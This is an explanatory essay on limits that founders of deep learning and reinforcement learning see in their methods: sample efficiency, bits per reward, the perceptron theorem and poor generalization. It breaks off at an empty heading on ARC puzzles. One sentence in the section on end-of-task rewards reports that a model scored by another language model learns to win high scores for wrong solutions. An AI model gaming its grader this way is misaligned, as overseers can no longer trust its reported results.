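# What the Founders of Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning Say Their Methods Cannot Do

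## The researchers, the two methods and the limits they named

Deep learning and reinforcement learning are behind most of today's best-known artificial intelligence, from image recognition to chatbots. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of simple computing units, adjusting the strengths of the connections between them step by step to reduce a measured error. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. Several people who built these methods have argued that the methods have serious limits and that people expect too much of them.

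Three of these critics shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Geoffrey Hinton helped to develop backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. In 2012 he and two students almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a competition to recognise objects in photographs (ACM, 2019). Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors across an image, and was the first to train one on handwritten digits. Yoshua Bengio introduced a way to represent a word's meaning as a long list of numbers. His group later introduced a form of attention, which lets a network select which parts of its input to use.

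Richard Sutton and his former doctoral supervisor, Andrew Barto, received the 2024 Turing Award for reinforcement learning. Amii's *Rich Sutton awarded A.M. Turing Award for Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) names temporal difference learning as their foremost contribution. With this method, a system learns to predict future reward by correcting each prediction against the one it makes a moment later, so it doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. Their 1998 textbook is still the standard reference.

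### How a network learns, and from what

Each unit in a network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The weights start out random. Training then presents an example, measures the error $L$ of the output, computes for every weight $w$ the slope of the error (how fast the error would rise if that weight grew slightly), and moves the weight a small step against the slope:

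$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Take a network with a single weight, an input of 2 and a right answer of 10. With $w = 3$ the output is 6 and the squared error is 16. The slope is $2 \times (6 - 10) \times 2 = -16$, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 4.6. The output becomes 9.2 and the error drops to 0.64. A large model does this for billions of weights at once, on a small batch of examples at a time, and backpropagation keeps the cost bearable by computing all the slopes in one pass from the output back towards the input.

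Learning methods that use gradient descent differ in where the error comes from. In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, such as the label "cat" for a photograph. In self-supervised learning, the network predicts a hidden or future part of the data, and that part serves as the right answer, so no human labels are needed.

In reinforcement learning, the agent never sees the right answer. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which the agent receives a representation of its environment's state at each time step and takes an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single real number, and enters a new state. The reward rates only the action taken, so the agent has to try other actions to find out whether they would have been better. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning is "model-free" when the agent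 learns what to do without learning to predict the effects of its actions. In a 2017 interview quoted in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that reinforcement learning goes on during normal interaction with the world, whereas supervised learning happens only in a special training phase, with a teaching signal that will be missing afterwards.

The methods also differ in how much information each example can provide. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton pointed out in their joint Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), that a label for one of $N$ categories conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits on average, or about 10 bits for a thousand categories. A reward also conveys only a few bits. Images, audio and video convey far more, which is the three researchers' main reason for favouring self-supervised learning.

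A current large language model (LLM) combines self-supervised, supervised and reinforcement learning. Its first and longest training is self-supervised: the network reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. A network with only this training continues text and may or may not do what a user asks. In the next stage, called post-training, developers usually start with supervised learning on chosen examples of good answers. They then turn to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole answer and receives a reward for it. Amii describes ChatGPT as trained in two phases, the second using reinforcement learning from human feedback, so that the reward reflects what people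 prefer. In mathematics and programming, the reward can instead depend on a check, such as whether a program passes its tests. An objection to supervised learning may therefore apply to only one stage of a chatbot's training.

### Three shortcomings and four kinds of claim

Bengio and colleagues compared these methods with human learning and named three shortcomings. Supervised learning needs too many labels and model-free RL far too many trials. Current systems are less robust than people to distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. And deep learning did best at perception and other quick, effortless tasks, while its use on tasks that take a deliberate sequence of steps was "still in its infancy". (They borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's labels for the two sorts of task, "system 1" and "system 2".)

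They expected larger models to work a lot better, but held that scaling alone would not remove these deficiencies. That claim is hard to test because developers have changed how they train language models since 2021 as well as making them much larger. Amii, for example, lists the reasoning of chatbots among the things that RL has improved. A new model that reasons well would therefore show that the third shortcoming can be overcome, but not that scaling alone had overcome it.

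Whether a later success refutes a critic depends on what the critic claimed. People often fail to distinguish between claims about an architecture, a training method, the systems of a particular year, and what to expect.

AIhub's *#AAAI20 Turing Award session* (2020) reports that Hinton teased LeCun at a 2020 conference by listing faults in convolutional networks, which cope well when an object shifts across the picture but less well when it rotates or changes size. This criticism applies to one architecture, or way of wiring units together. A convolutional network that generalised to new viewpoints as quickly as people do would therefore refute it, but a network with a different architecture, such as the one Hinton was there to present, would not. A limit that is a theorem can be refuted only by finding an error in the proof.

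At the same event, LeCun defined deep learning as assembling modules with adjustable parameters and optimising those parameters with a gradient-based method. Since this definition doesn't involve labels, he argued, the limits that people ascribe to deep learning are really limits of supervised learning. To refute a claim that supervised learning lacks some ability, someone has to produce that ability with supervised learning; producing it with self-supervised learning would only support LeCun. One old objection to gradient training was refuted by using the method itself. Critics expected networks to get stuck in local minima, settings of the weights from which every small step makes the error worse even though much better settings exist elsewhere. LeCun recalled in *Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 profile in Communications of the ACM, that the matter was settled by experiments rather than theorems.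 Minima bad enough to trap the training turned out to be relatively rare, and larger networks were easier to optimise.

LeCun also said in that profile that the smartest AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. He was describing the systems of 2019, so only a test of those systems could prove him wrong. A much better model in 2026 shows that the weakness was temporary, which contradicts anyone who called it permanent.

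A complaint that expectations are too high is wrong if the forecast it disputes comes true on time. It can be right even about a method that has no limit in principle, if progress is slower than people promised. Such complaints are often too vague to test. For example, Bengio told Communications of the ACM that human-level AI "might take a very long time", which is hard to refute because he said only that it "might".

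### What Minsky and Papert proved in 1969

The best-known confusion between these claims concerns the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt invented. In its simplest form it is one threshold unit. Give it two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. The unit fires if $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 > \theta$, where $\theta$ is its threshold, and otherwise stays off. Now ask it to compute exclusive-or, that is, to fire when exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are four possible inputs, and each one imposes an inequality:

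- (0, 0) must leave the unit off: $0 \le \theta$
- (1, 1) must leave it off: $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$
- (1, 0) must make it fire: $w_1 > \theta$
- (0, 1) must make it fire: $w_2 > \theta$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $w_1 + w_2 \le 2\theta$, and adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. No numbers satisfy both, so no amount of data or training will help.

Adding one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) removes the difficulty. One hidden unit computes OR with a threshold of 0.5, and another computes AND with a threshold of 1.5. Both give each input a weight of 1. The output unit gives OR a weight of +1 and AND a weight of −1, and fires when the total exceeds 0.5.

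| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | OR − AND | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fires |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | fires |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a much more general result in *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied machines that apply any number of feature detectors, each computing any function of a limited group of inputs, and then take a weighted sum of the results. The lecture chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* sets out their theorem on parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs is on. For $n$ inputs, at least one detector has to examine all $n$ of them. The proof again works by adding inequalities. Suppose every detector ignores at least one input. Flipping an input that a detector ignores leaves its result unchanged but turns an odd pattern into an even one, so the weighted sums add up to the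 same total over all odd patterns as over all even ones. But to compute parity, the weighted sum must exceed the threshold for every odd pattern and for no even pattern, which would make the odd total larger.

The theorem rules out computing parity from units that each examine only some of the inputs. Exclusive-or is parity with two inputs, and the hidden layer above is consistent with the theorem because its OR and AND units each examine both inputs. The same construction extends to $n$ inputs with $n$ hidden units, each of which examines every input. The $k$-th unit fires when at least $k$ inputs are on, and the output weights alternate between +1 and −1.

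Setting weights by hand shows only that a solution exists. Gradient descent cannot find it in a network of threshold units, because their output jumps from off to on, so a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing and the slope is zero. Smooth units give every weight a usable slope, which lets backpropagation train the hidden layer. In 1969 nobody had an efficient way to train such networks, and Minsky and Papert doubted that anything would come of them. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", in a passage reproduced by Quotewise, and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgment. O'Toole (2026), in *Our Intuitive Judgment That the Extension Is Sterile*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That may be an overstatement, since Minsky and Papert said they were relying on intuition, but they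 were wrong.

The book contained a theorem about one class of machines, a correct account of what people could train in 1969, and a bad guess about the future. Many readers concluded that neural networks could not work, which follows from none of these. Hinton, who began graduate work in 1972, told *Communications of the ACM* that the book hadn't said so, but that the field read it that way and thought he was crazy. Funding for neural networks fell substantially for about fifteen years, though *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* notes that the downturn had several causes. Mikel Olazaran, in *Social Studies of Science*, traces the official verdict against neural networks to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach in which people program explicit rules, and to its hold over resources and authority. The book was also partly to blame for the misreading. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted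 to some hostility behind the research and wrote that the book misleadingly suggested that its class of networks was the heart of the whole approach.

By then a network had learned exclusive-or from examples, after 2,232 repetitions of a training cycle. Papert asked whether one should be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly. He and Minsky warned that results on toy problems might not hold at realistic sizes. This was another forecast, and it was wrong. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2021 that simply enlarging deep learning systems often improved them dramatically. Minsky maintained, in recollections published by Web of Stories, that it was a "false rumor" that anyone had overcome the limits. He was right that the theorem still held, but it had never covered networks whose hidden units see the whole input.

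Papert's own lesson was that such questions are hard to answer. He and Minsky had worked on perceptrons for years before they set out to find the limits, and they still sometimes needed years more to prove a single intuition or discover that it was seriously flawed.

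## How many examples and trials learning takes

In the 1980s, a network needed more than 2,000 repetitions to learn exclusive-or, a problem with only four cases. Networks have since learned much harder things, but they still seem to need far more examples and practice than people do. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton attribute this to how little information labels and rewards contain.

### Bits per signal

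One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such answers can pick out one item from 1,024, so a label for one of 1,000 categories carries at most about 10 bits. In general, a value chosen from $N$ possibilities carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. The result of a game that ends in a win or a loss therefore carries at most 1 bit, however long the game was, and the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

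A new network has random weights, so it must learn everything about a task through training. A photograph contains a great deal of information, but in supervised learning the error depends only on the label, so training pushes the network to extract only what it needs to predict the label. Learning from reward requires it to extract even less. A network learning from labels therefore needs many examples, and one learning from reward alone needs an enormous number of trials. This is why Bengio and colleagues prefer self-supervised learning.

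LeCun had made the same case in 2016 with a famous comparison of intelligence to a cake. As Synced recorded it, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning (roughly what he later called self-supervised learning), the icing is supervised learning and the cherry is reinforcement learning. Slides by LeCun (2017) list a few bits of information for some samples in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample in supervised learning, and millions of bits per sample in unsupervised learning. He added that he wasn't criticizing reinforcement learning, which his own laboratory at Facebook had just used to win a competition in the shooting game Doom.

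These figures are upper bounds. A signal with $N$ possible values supplies $\log_2 N$ bits only when all the values are equally likely beforehand, and the next word of a sentence is usually much easier to predict. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimates that a token supplies at most 16 bits early in pretraining (the long first stage of predicting text) but only about 3 bits for most of it.

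A network doesn't keep all of that either. In the 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel divides the storage in the 70 billion weights of a version of Meta's Llama 3 by the roughly 15 trillion tokens it was trained on, and gets 0.07 bits per token. If Ord's 3 bits per token is about right, the model could store roughly a fortieth of the information in the text.

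Counting bits also ignores what the bits are about. A page of random digits supplies 3.3 bits per digit and teaches nothing, while a single bit recording that a bridge design failed may be very useful. LeCun concedes this on his slide, where he calls the millions of bits from video "unreliable". So a signal with few bits limits how fast a system starting from nothing can learn from reward alone, but a signal with many bits doesn't mean the system will learn a lot.

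### How much play an Atari agent needs

The best-known measurements come from old Atari video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) collects figures for DQN, the DeepMind system that made deep RL popular, and for two of its successors. Performance is measured as the median score over 57 games, with human performance set at 100%. The games run at 60 frames per second, so frames can be converted into hours of play.

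| Agent | Frames needed to reach the human level | Hours of play |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | not reached after 200 million | more than 926 |
| Distributional DQN (2017) | 70 million | 324 |
| Rainbow (2017) | 18 million | 83 |

Rainbow combined several improvements to DQN. Irpan's figure for it is approximate because he read it off a chart. Most people pick up an Atari game within minutes. Learning also took many trials outside Atari. Irpan reports that simulated robots needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn simple movements, even though the agent received the position and speed of every joint directly instead of having to learn from pixels.

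Learning board games also took many trials. In *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (The Gradient, 2018), Andrey Kurenkov points out that AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, needed millions of games to reach a rating that most people would reach almost at once. He blames starting from scratch. Someone new to a board game asks what the aim is, reads the rules and remembers similar games, whereas an agent that learns only from reward has to learn what winning is by losing thousands of times. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games even though it had the rules built in.

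The Atari gap then closed faster than these critics might have expected. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues published EfficientZero, which scored above the human median after about two hours of play per game, roughly a fortieth of what Rainbow needed. The test used only 26 games, however, which its designers had picked partly because existing agents could already learn them. EfficientZero learns to predict the results of its actions and uses the predictions to plan. It also compares its internal prediction of the next screen with the actual screen, so it learns from every frame, even when the score doesn't change. Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, practises inside a learned model of the game. Its third version (2023) learned to find diamonds in Minecraft with no human examples, though this still took the equivalent of weeks of continuous play.

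These results show that RL agents can learn Atari games as quickly as people. They are weaker evidence against the claim in the Turing lecture, which was about *model-free* RL. BBF, an agent that Max Schwarzer and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a closer test of that claim because it doesn't plan. It also reached roughly human scores in two hours, but it too had an extra training task of predicting its own future internal states. Both agents therefore got much of their information from predicting what came next, as the cake comparison would suggest.

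Sample efficiency (how much a learner improves for each example or trial) matters more when trials are harder to get. Irpan accepts that it doesn't matter when a simulator can produce endless practice, as it can for games, but he thinks most real problems aren't like that. Bengio and colleagues name medical image analysis, autonomous driving and translation between languages with little written text as fields where needing fewer examples would be crucial.

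### What a single reward at the end can teach

The argument has resumed because RL now trains language models on tasks with very long answers. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described this training to Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw" and gave the example of a maths problem. The model makes a hundred attempts, and three of them end with the right answer. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any mistakes the model later corrected.

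Learning whether an attempt succeeded supplies little information, even on generous assumptions. If 3% of attempts succeed, each result supplies about 0.19 bits on average, so all hundred supply about 19 bits. Reading one worked solution of 500 tokens would supply 1,500 bits at Ord's rate of 3 bits per token. Most of those bits would concern wording rather than mathematics, but the difference is still large.

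Reinforcement learning becomes less efficient as tasks get longer. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and still earn a single number, often just pass or fail. Writing those tokens also takes much more computation than reading them would, since the model can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time.

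Karpathy thinks people learn by going back over a solution and deciding which parts went well, not by working through a problem hundreds of times and reinforcing everything they did on the lucky attempts. Developers could imitate this by rewarding each step, but partial solutions are hard to score automatically. When a second language model does the scoring, the model being trained tends to learn how to get high scores for wrong solutions.

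An older way around the problem is Hindsight Experience Replay, a method that treats whatever happened as if it had been the goal. Peng (2019), in *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, reports that the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel used it as his example when he answered LeCun with a cake covered in cherries. Suppose a robot tries to push a block to point A and the block ends up at point B. The attempt earns no reward for reaching A, but the robot can still learn from it how to reach B. This works well when goals are places, but it is hard to see how it would help with a failed proof, which usually doesn't prove anything else of interest.

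In *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, another of his 2025 interviews, Patel asked Sutton how anyone could learn from a reward as rare as selling a start-up after ten years. Sutton replied that temporal difference learning already handles this. A chess program learns a value function, which predicts the final result from the current position. If capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning from 50% to 70%, the program treats the increase as a reward for the move.

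That explains how an agent can learn before the game is over. But information is still scarce, because the value function had to be learned from the results of earlier games. Patel pressed this point by asking whether the method could take in everything a new employee picks up on the job. Sutton said he wasn't sure. He then gave what seems to me the better answer, which is that an agent learns from more than reward. It also sees what follows each of its actions, and from this it can learn a model of how the world responds. Reward is a small but crucial part of that model.

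Sutton and LeCun, then, largely agree on the arithmetic. Both want a system to learn mostly by predicting what it will observe. LeCun objects to learning from reward alone, whereas Sutton counts this prediction as part of reinforcement learning and wants the agent to do it while acting.

### Why reward works better after pretraining

If a reward supplies so little, it is puzzling that RL improves language models at all. Part of the answer is that the information in a pass-or-fail result depends on how often the model passes. For a success rate $p$, the average is

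$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 100,000 |

A model with random weights has a success rate far below the bottom row of the table. If it picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, its chance of producing one particular five-token answer is 1 in $10^{25}$, so it would practically never receive a reward. Pretraining can raise the success rate on many problems to near the top of the table, where each attempt yields a useful fraction of a bit.

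Karpathy told Patel that developers need a language model before they can build an agent that operates web pages. He learned this from a failure at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that was supposed to do so with a keyboard and mouse. It began with no knowledge of language or the web, and rewards were so rare that it couldn't learn. Developers now build such agents on top of a language model.

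Pretraining also reduces how much the reward has to teach. Suppose a model can already produce 1,000 different approaches to a type of problem, and one of them works best. Picking it out takes only about 10 bits. Learning the approach from nothing might take millions. The premise that everything a network knows about a task must come through its reward is therefore true of DQN and false of a chatbot. (Whether RL can also give a model reasoning abilities that it didn't have before is a separate dispute.)

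Patel raised the success of this combination with Sutton, citing models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because the consequences of assumptions can be computed, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. This difference limits what can be concluded from the Olympiad results. An attempt at a mathematical problem takes few resources and a program can often check the answer, so a developer can run millions of attempts, which is possible for few jobs outside a computer.

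### Is the comparison with people fair?

LeCun's favourite example is learning to drive. In Fridman's interview *Yann LeCun*, he says that most teenagers learn in about 20 hours, while a car can't learn to drive properly even with millions of hours of simulated practice. His claim about cars is out of date, since driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Twenty hours is a round number, but tripling it would barely narrow the gap.

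A bigger difficulty is that the teenager has been alive for sixteen years, or something like 80,000 waking hours. LeCun agrees that the background knowledge gained in that time explains the difference. A driver on a cliff road knows what will happen if she turns the wheel towards the edge, whereas an agent without a model of the world would have to go over the cliff thousands of times to find out. He wants to know how people acquire this knowledge, and thinks babies get most of it by watching, since they can hardly act.

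The fair comparison, then, is between a teenager learning to drive and a *pretrained* network learning a new task, and networks do much better in that comparison. Karpathy recalled that he was amazed when a model that could only continue text became a conversational assistant after a little extra training on example conversations, and kept its knowledge. Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights.

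Pretraining itself still requires a lot of data. A child who heard 20,000 words a day for eighteen years would hear about 130 million words. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many. Some of the extra text covers more than any child learns, including dozens of languages and several programming languages. The child also gets years of sight, sound and touch that the word count leaves out. Neither difference obviously accounts for a factor of 100,000, but because of them, the factor doesn't measure how much better the child's learning method is.

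Another objection is that people don't start from nothing at birth. Karpathy gives the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of being born. It can't have learned that from reward so quickly, so evolution must have built it in. He calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network the head start that animals inherit.

Patel objected that the human genome is too small for this. He put it at three gigabytes, but its three billion letters, at two bits each, come to only about 0.75 gigabytes. A brain has around 100 trillion connections, so the genome could store less than a thousandth of a bit for each. Patel concluded that evolution mostly gave us a way to learn, rather than knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed, though he said pretraining also gives models some of both.

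The zebra still shows that a small genome can specify a complicated skill. But evolution could not have prepared anyone for driving or algebra in particular, so whatever it supplied must be general enough to help with things our ancestors never met. If so, the objection explains some of human efficiency, but that efficiency is still real, and the explanation doesn't help a developer who has only 200 scans of a rare disease.

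### Hinton's change of mind about backpropagation

Hinton has taken both sides of this question. In September 2017 he told Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation and favored throwing it all away and starting again. He didn't think the brain worked that way, and said people clearly don't need all that labeled data.

The point about labels was a good objection to supervised learning, but it didn't require anyone to give up backpropagation. Researchers soon used backpropagation to train language models on unlabelled text. In their 2021 Turing lecture, Bengio and colleagues, including Hinton, call it very surprising that following the slope of the error has proved so effective.

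Even so, he kept looking for a replacement for backpropagation. In late 2022 he proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which has no backward pass and trains each layer separately to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data. He reported that it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and didn't generalise quite as well on several of his test problems.

In 2023, Hinton told MIT Technology Review that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. He said that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model has at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He also thought that people lose their advantage in learning from few examples when they are compared with a pretrained model. He argued that identical copies of a network can train on different data and share what they learned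 by combining their weight changes, whereas people have to explain things in words. He repeated this argument about sharing in his 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford.

The argument from connections is about how much knowledge fits into each connection, while the Turing lecture was about sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each example. A learner can easily be good at one and bad at the other. Someone who lives to seventy has about 45,000 connections for every second of life, so a brain can be wasteful with connections but has to be careful with experience. Llama 3's 70-billion-weight version is in the opposite position, since it was trained on over 200 tokens for every weight. Backpropagation could therefore be better than the brain at compressing a vast amount of text into a small network and still be worse at learning from limited experience.

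## Performance outside the training data

A network will eventually encounter a case that wasn't among its training examples, however many it learned from. How well it performs on such cases is separate from how fast it learned, and standard tests barely measure it.

### What a test score promises

Developers usually hold some examples back from training and count the network's mistakes on them. This works under what statisticians call the iid assumption (for "independent and identically distributed"). Every example, whether for training or for testing, is a separate random draw from the same distribution $P$. What a developer wants to know is the expected error on a fresh draw,

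$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x), y)]$$

where $f$ is the network, $x$ an input, $y$ the right answer and $L$ the error. If the assumption holds, the average error on the held-out examples is a good estimate of this. For a network that gets 10% of 10,000 held-out photographs wrong, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 10{,}000}$, or 0.3 percentage points.

But the estimate applies only to $P$. Suppose 90% of the cow photographs in a collection show cows on grass, and a network recognises 99% of those but only 9% of cows anywhere else. It scores 90% on the collection. A farmer who takes half his photographs on grass and half in barns or on roads will get 54% from the same network. A bigger test set from the original collection would still have given a score of about 90%.

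In their Turing lecture, Bengio and colleagues called it unrealistic to assume that a system will be tested on data from the same distribution it was trained on. The world keeps changing, partly because people and other agents act on it, and a learner always has more to discover as its horizon widens. In practice, they wrote, the best AI systems tend to do worse in the field than in the laboratory. People, by contrast, can understand combinations of ideas they have almost certainly never met, as long as the ideas are familiar and fit together in a familiar way. Someone who has driven only at home can cope with a city that has unusual traffic rules, or imagine driving a vehicle on the moon.

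### What Sutton, Sutskever and LeCun claim

Sutton, LeCun and Ilya Sutskever have all complained that networks perform poorly outside their training data, but they give different explanations, and evidence against one explanation may not count against the others.

Sutton blames gradient descent. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that training only makes a network solve the problems it has seen. If many settings of the weights would do that, some will also work on new data and some won't, and nothing in the algorithm favours the ones that will. When networks do generalize well, it is because researchers kept trying things until they found a design that did. (He counts the way new training can wipe out old skills as one more case of bad generalization.)

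Gradient descent tends towards some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well, so the claim that it has no preferences is not literally true. Suppose a network's output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and its only training example has the input (1, 2) and the answer 5. Any weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fit perfectly, including (5, 0) and (0, 2.5). Gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, because each step changes the weights in proportion to the inputs. The same is true of any linear model with more weights than examples. Daniel Soudry and colleagues similarly proved in 2018 that gradient descent moves linear classifiers towards the widest possible margin between two classes.

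Sutton could reply that a preference for small weights doesn't always lead to the correct ones. If the answer depends only on the second input, the right weights are (0, 2.5), and (1, 2) will give wrong answers as soon as the first input varies on its own. It's also unclear how much gradient descent contributes to deep networks' performance on new examples. In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until some fit a small training set. These networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent, which suggests that much of their success comes from the architecture, which people chose. The experiments had to be small, since nobody could guess the weights of a large network, but the results fit Sutton's account rather well.

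If he is right that researchers produce generalization by keeping whatever does well on their tests, then networks should generalize best in the ways researchers thought to test, and fail more often in other ways.

Sutskever was one of the two students who entered the 2012 ImageNet competition with Hinton. He later co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel, in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, that the models of that time "generalize dramatically worse than people", though he thinks there is probably a way to build better ones. He was puzzled that models could do so well on hard tests and still make basic mistakes. In his example, a user reports a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second one. When the user reports that, the model brings back the first.

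Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever both expected the second to have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more. He suspects that developers also take inspiration from well-known tests when they choose tasks for RL, because they want good scores on release day. If so, a model's score is a poor guide to what it can do elsewhere.

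Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain the human advantage in vision and movement. Since evolution can't have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, he concludes that people may simply have a better learning method. That inference is reasonable, but it isn't based on a measurement. He called the gap "super obvious", and when Patel asked how to close it, he said he had opinions that he wasn't free to discuss.

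In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun says that developers pay experts to write answers and then train the model on them. The supply of possible questions is endless, so covering them all gets ridiculously expensive. Developers cover the common questions and leave out many rarer ones. When a user asks one of those, LeCun says, a system that had seemed amazingly smart can suddenly look totally stupid, just because nobody trained it on that version of the question.

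In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a simple way to measure such a tail. The chance that the next item is new is roughly the number of items seen exactly once divided by the total number seen. If a log of a million questions contains 400,000 that appear only once, the next question has about a 40% chance of being new.

For chatbots, the true share of new questions is probably higher, since people rarely word a request the same way twice. Chatbots are useful despite this, so a model must fail only on questions that differ from its training data in some way that matters. LeCun's argument therefore also needs the premise that models generalize badly, which Sutton and Sutskever assert. The argument is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a program can check many of the answers and developers don't have to pay an expert for each one.

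### What image classifiers had learned

Much of the classic evidence about generalization comes from image recognition. In 2013 Christian Szegedy, Sutskever and colleagues took photographs that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would alter its answer. They could nearly always find one too small for people to notice. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Many of these altered pictures, called "adversarial examples", also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so the fault was not limited to one set of weights.

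Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered an explanation a year later. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs. Move each input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if its weight is negative. Every one of these changes pushes the sum in the same direction, so it rises by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values. If a model computes a weighted sum of these values, with weights of average size 0.01, changing each value by $\epsilon = 0.007$ in the direction that increases the sum raises it by about 10.5, which can easily change the answer. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about 0.03. In the best-known example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a change with $\epsilon = 0.007$ switched a model's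 classification of an image from "panda", at 58% confidence, to "gibbon", at 99%.

Such images rarely arise by chance, so a network can have an excellent test score and still be vulnerable to anyone who makes them deliberately. Training on altered images helps, but progress has been slow. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Accuracy on the unaltered pictures is close to 100%. In a small trial, people classified only about 90% of the altered pictures correctly, so some of the attacks had made the pictures ambiguous.

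Bengio and colleagues say that adversarial attacks exploit the large difference between the information people and networks use to recognise objects. Robert Geirhos and colleagues measured one such difference in a 2019 paper, using 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people chose one of the two, they went by shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs with random textures and trained the same architecture on those, and the figure rose to 81%. The architecture could therefore learn to use shape, but it had not needed to on ordinary photographs because texture was enough to get the labels right.

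In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues named this class of failures "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data, and on test data from the same source, but isn't the rule people intended. Recognising cows by the grass they stand on is a real example, although the percentages above were invented. Held-out examples can't expose a shortcut that also works on them. Shortcuts also illustrate Sutton's point, since texture and shape both solved the training problem and gradient descent produced networks that relied mainly on texture.

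Benjamin Recht and colleagues ran a much gentler test in 2019. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing networks on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet network dropped from 83% to 72%.

Every network lost accuracy on the new images, which were meant to be equivalent to the old ones. But the networks stayed in almost the same order, and an improvement on the old test generally went with a slightly larger one on the new test. This showed that the progress was real. If years of competition on the same test images had produced networks that were good at those images and little else, as people had suspected, the apparent progress should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones.

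Much of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet later turned out to come from how Recht's team had chosen the new images. They had matched the new images to the old ones by the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed the labelled object. With only a few workers per picture, some unclear pictures got high agreement by luck, so the new set was harder than its agreement rates suggested. Logan Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this in 2020 and could explain all but 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop. The study is therefore weak evidence that networks are fragile, but the correction doesn't affect its finding about rankings.

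### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

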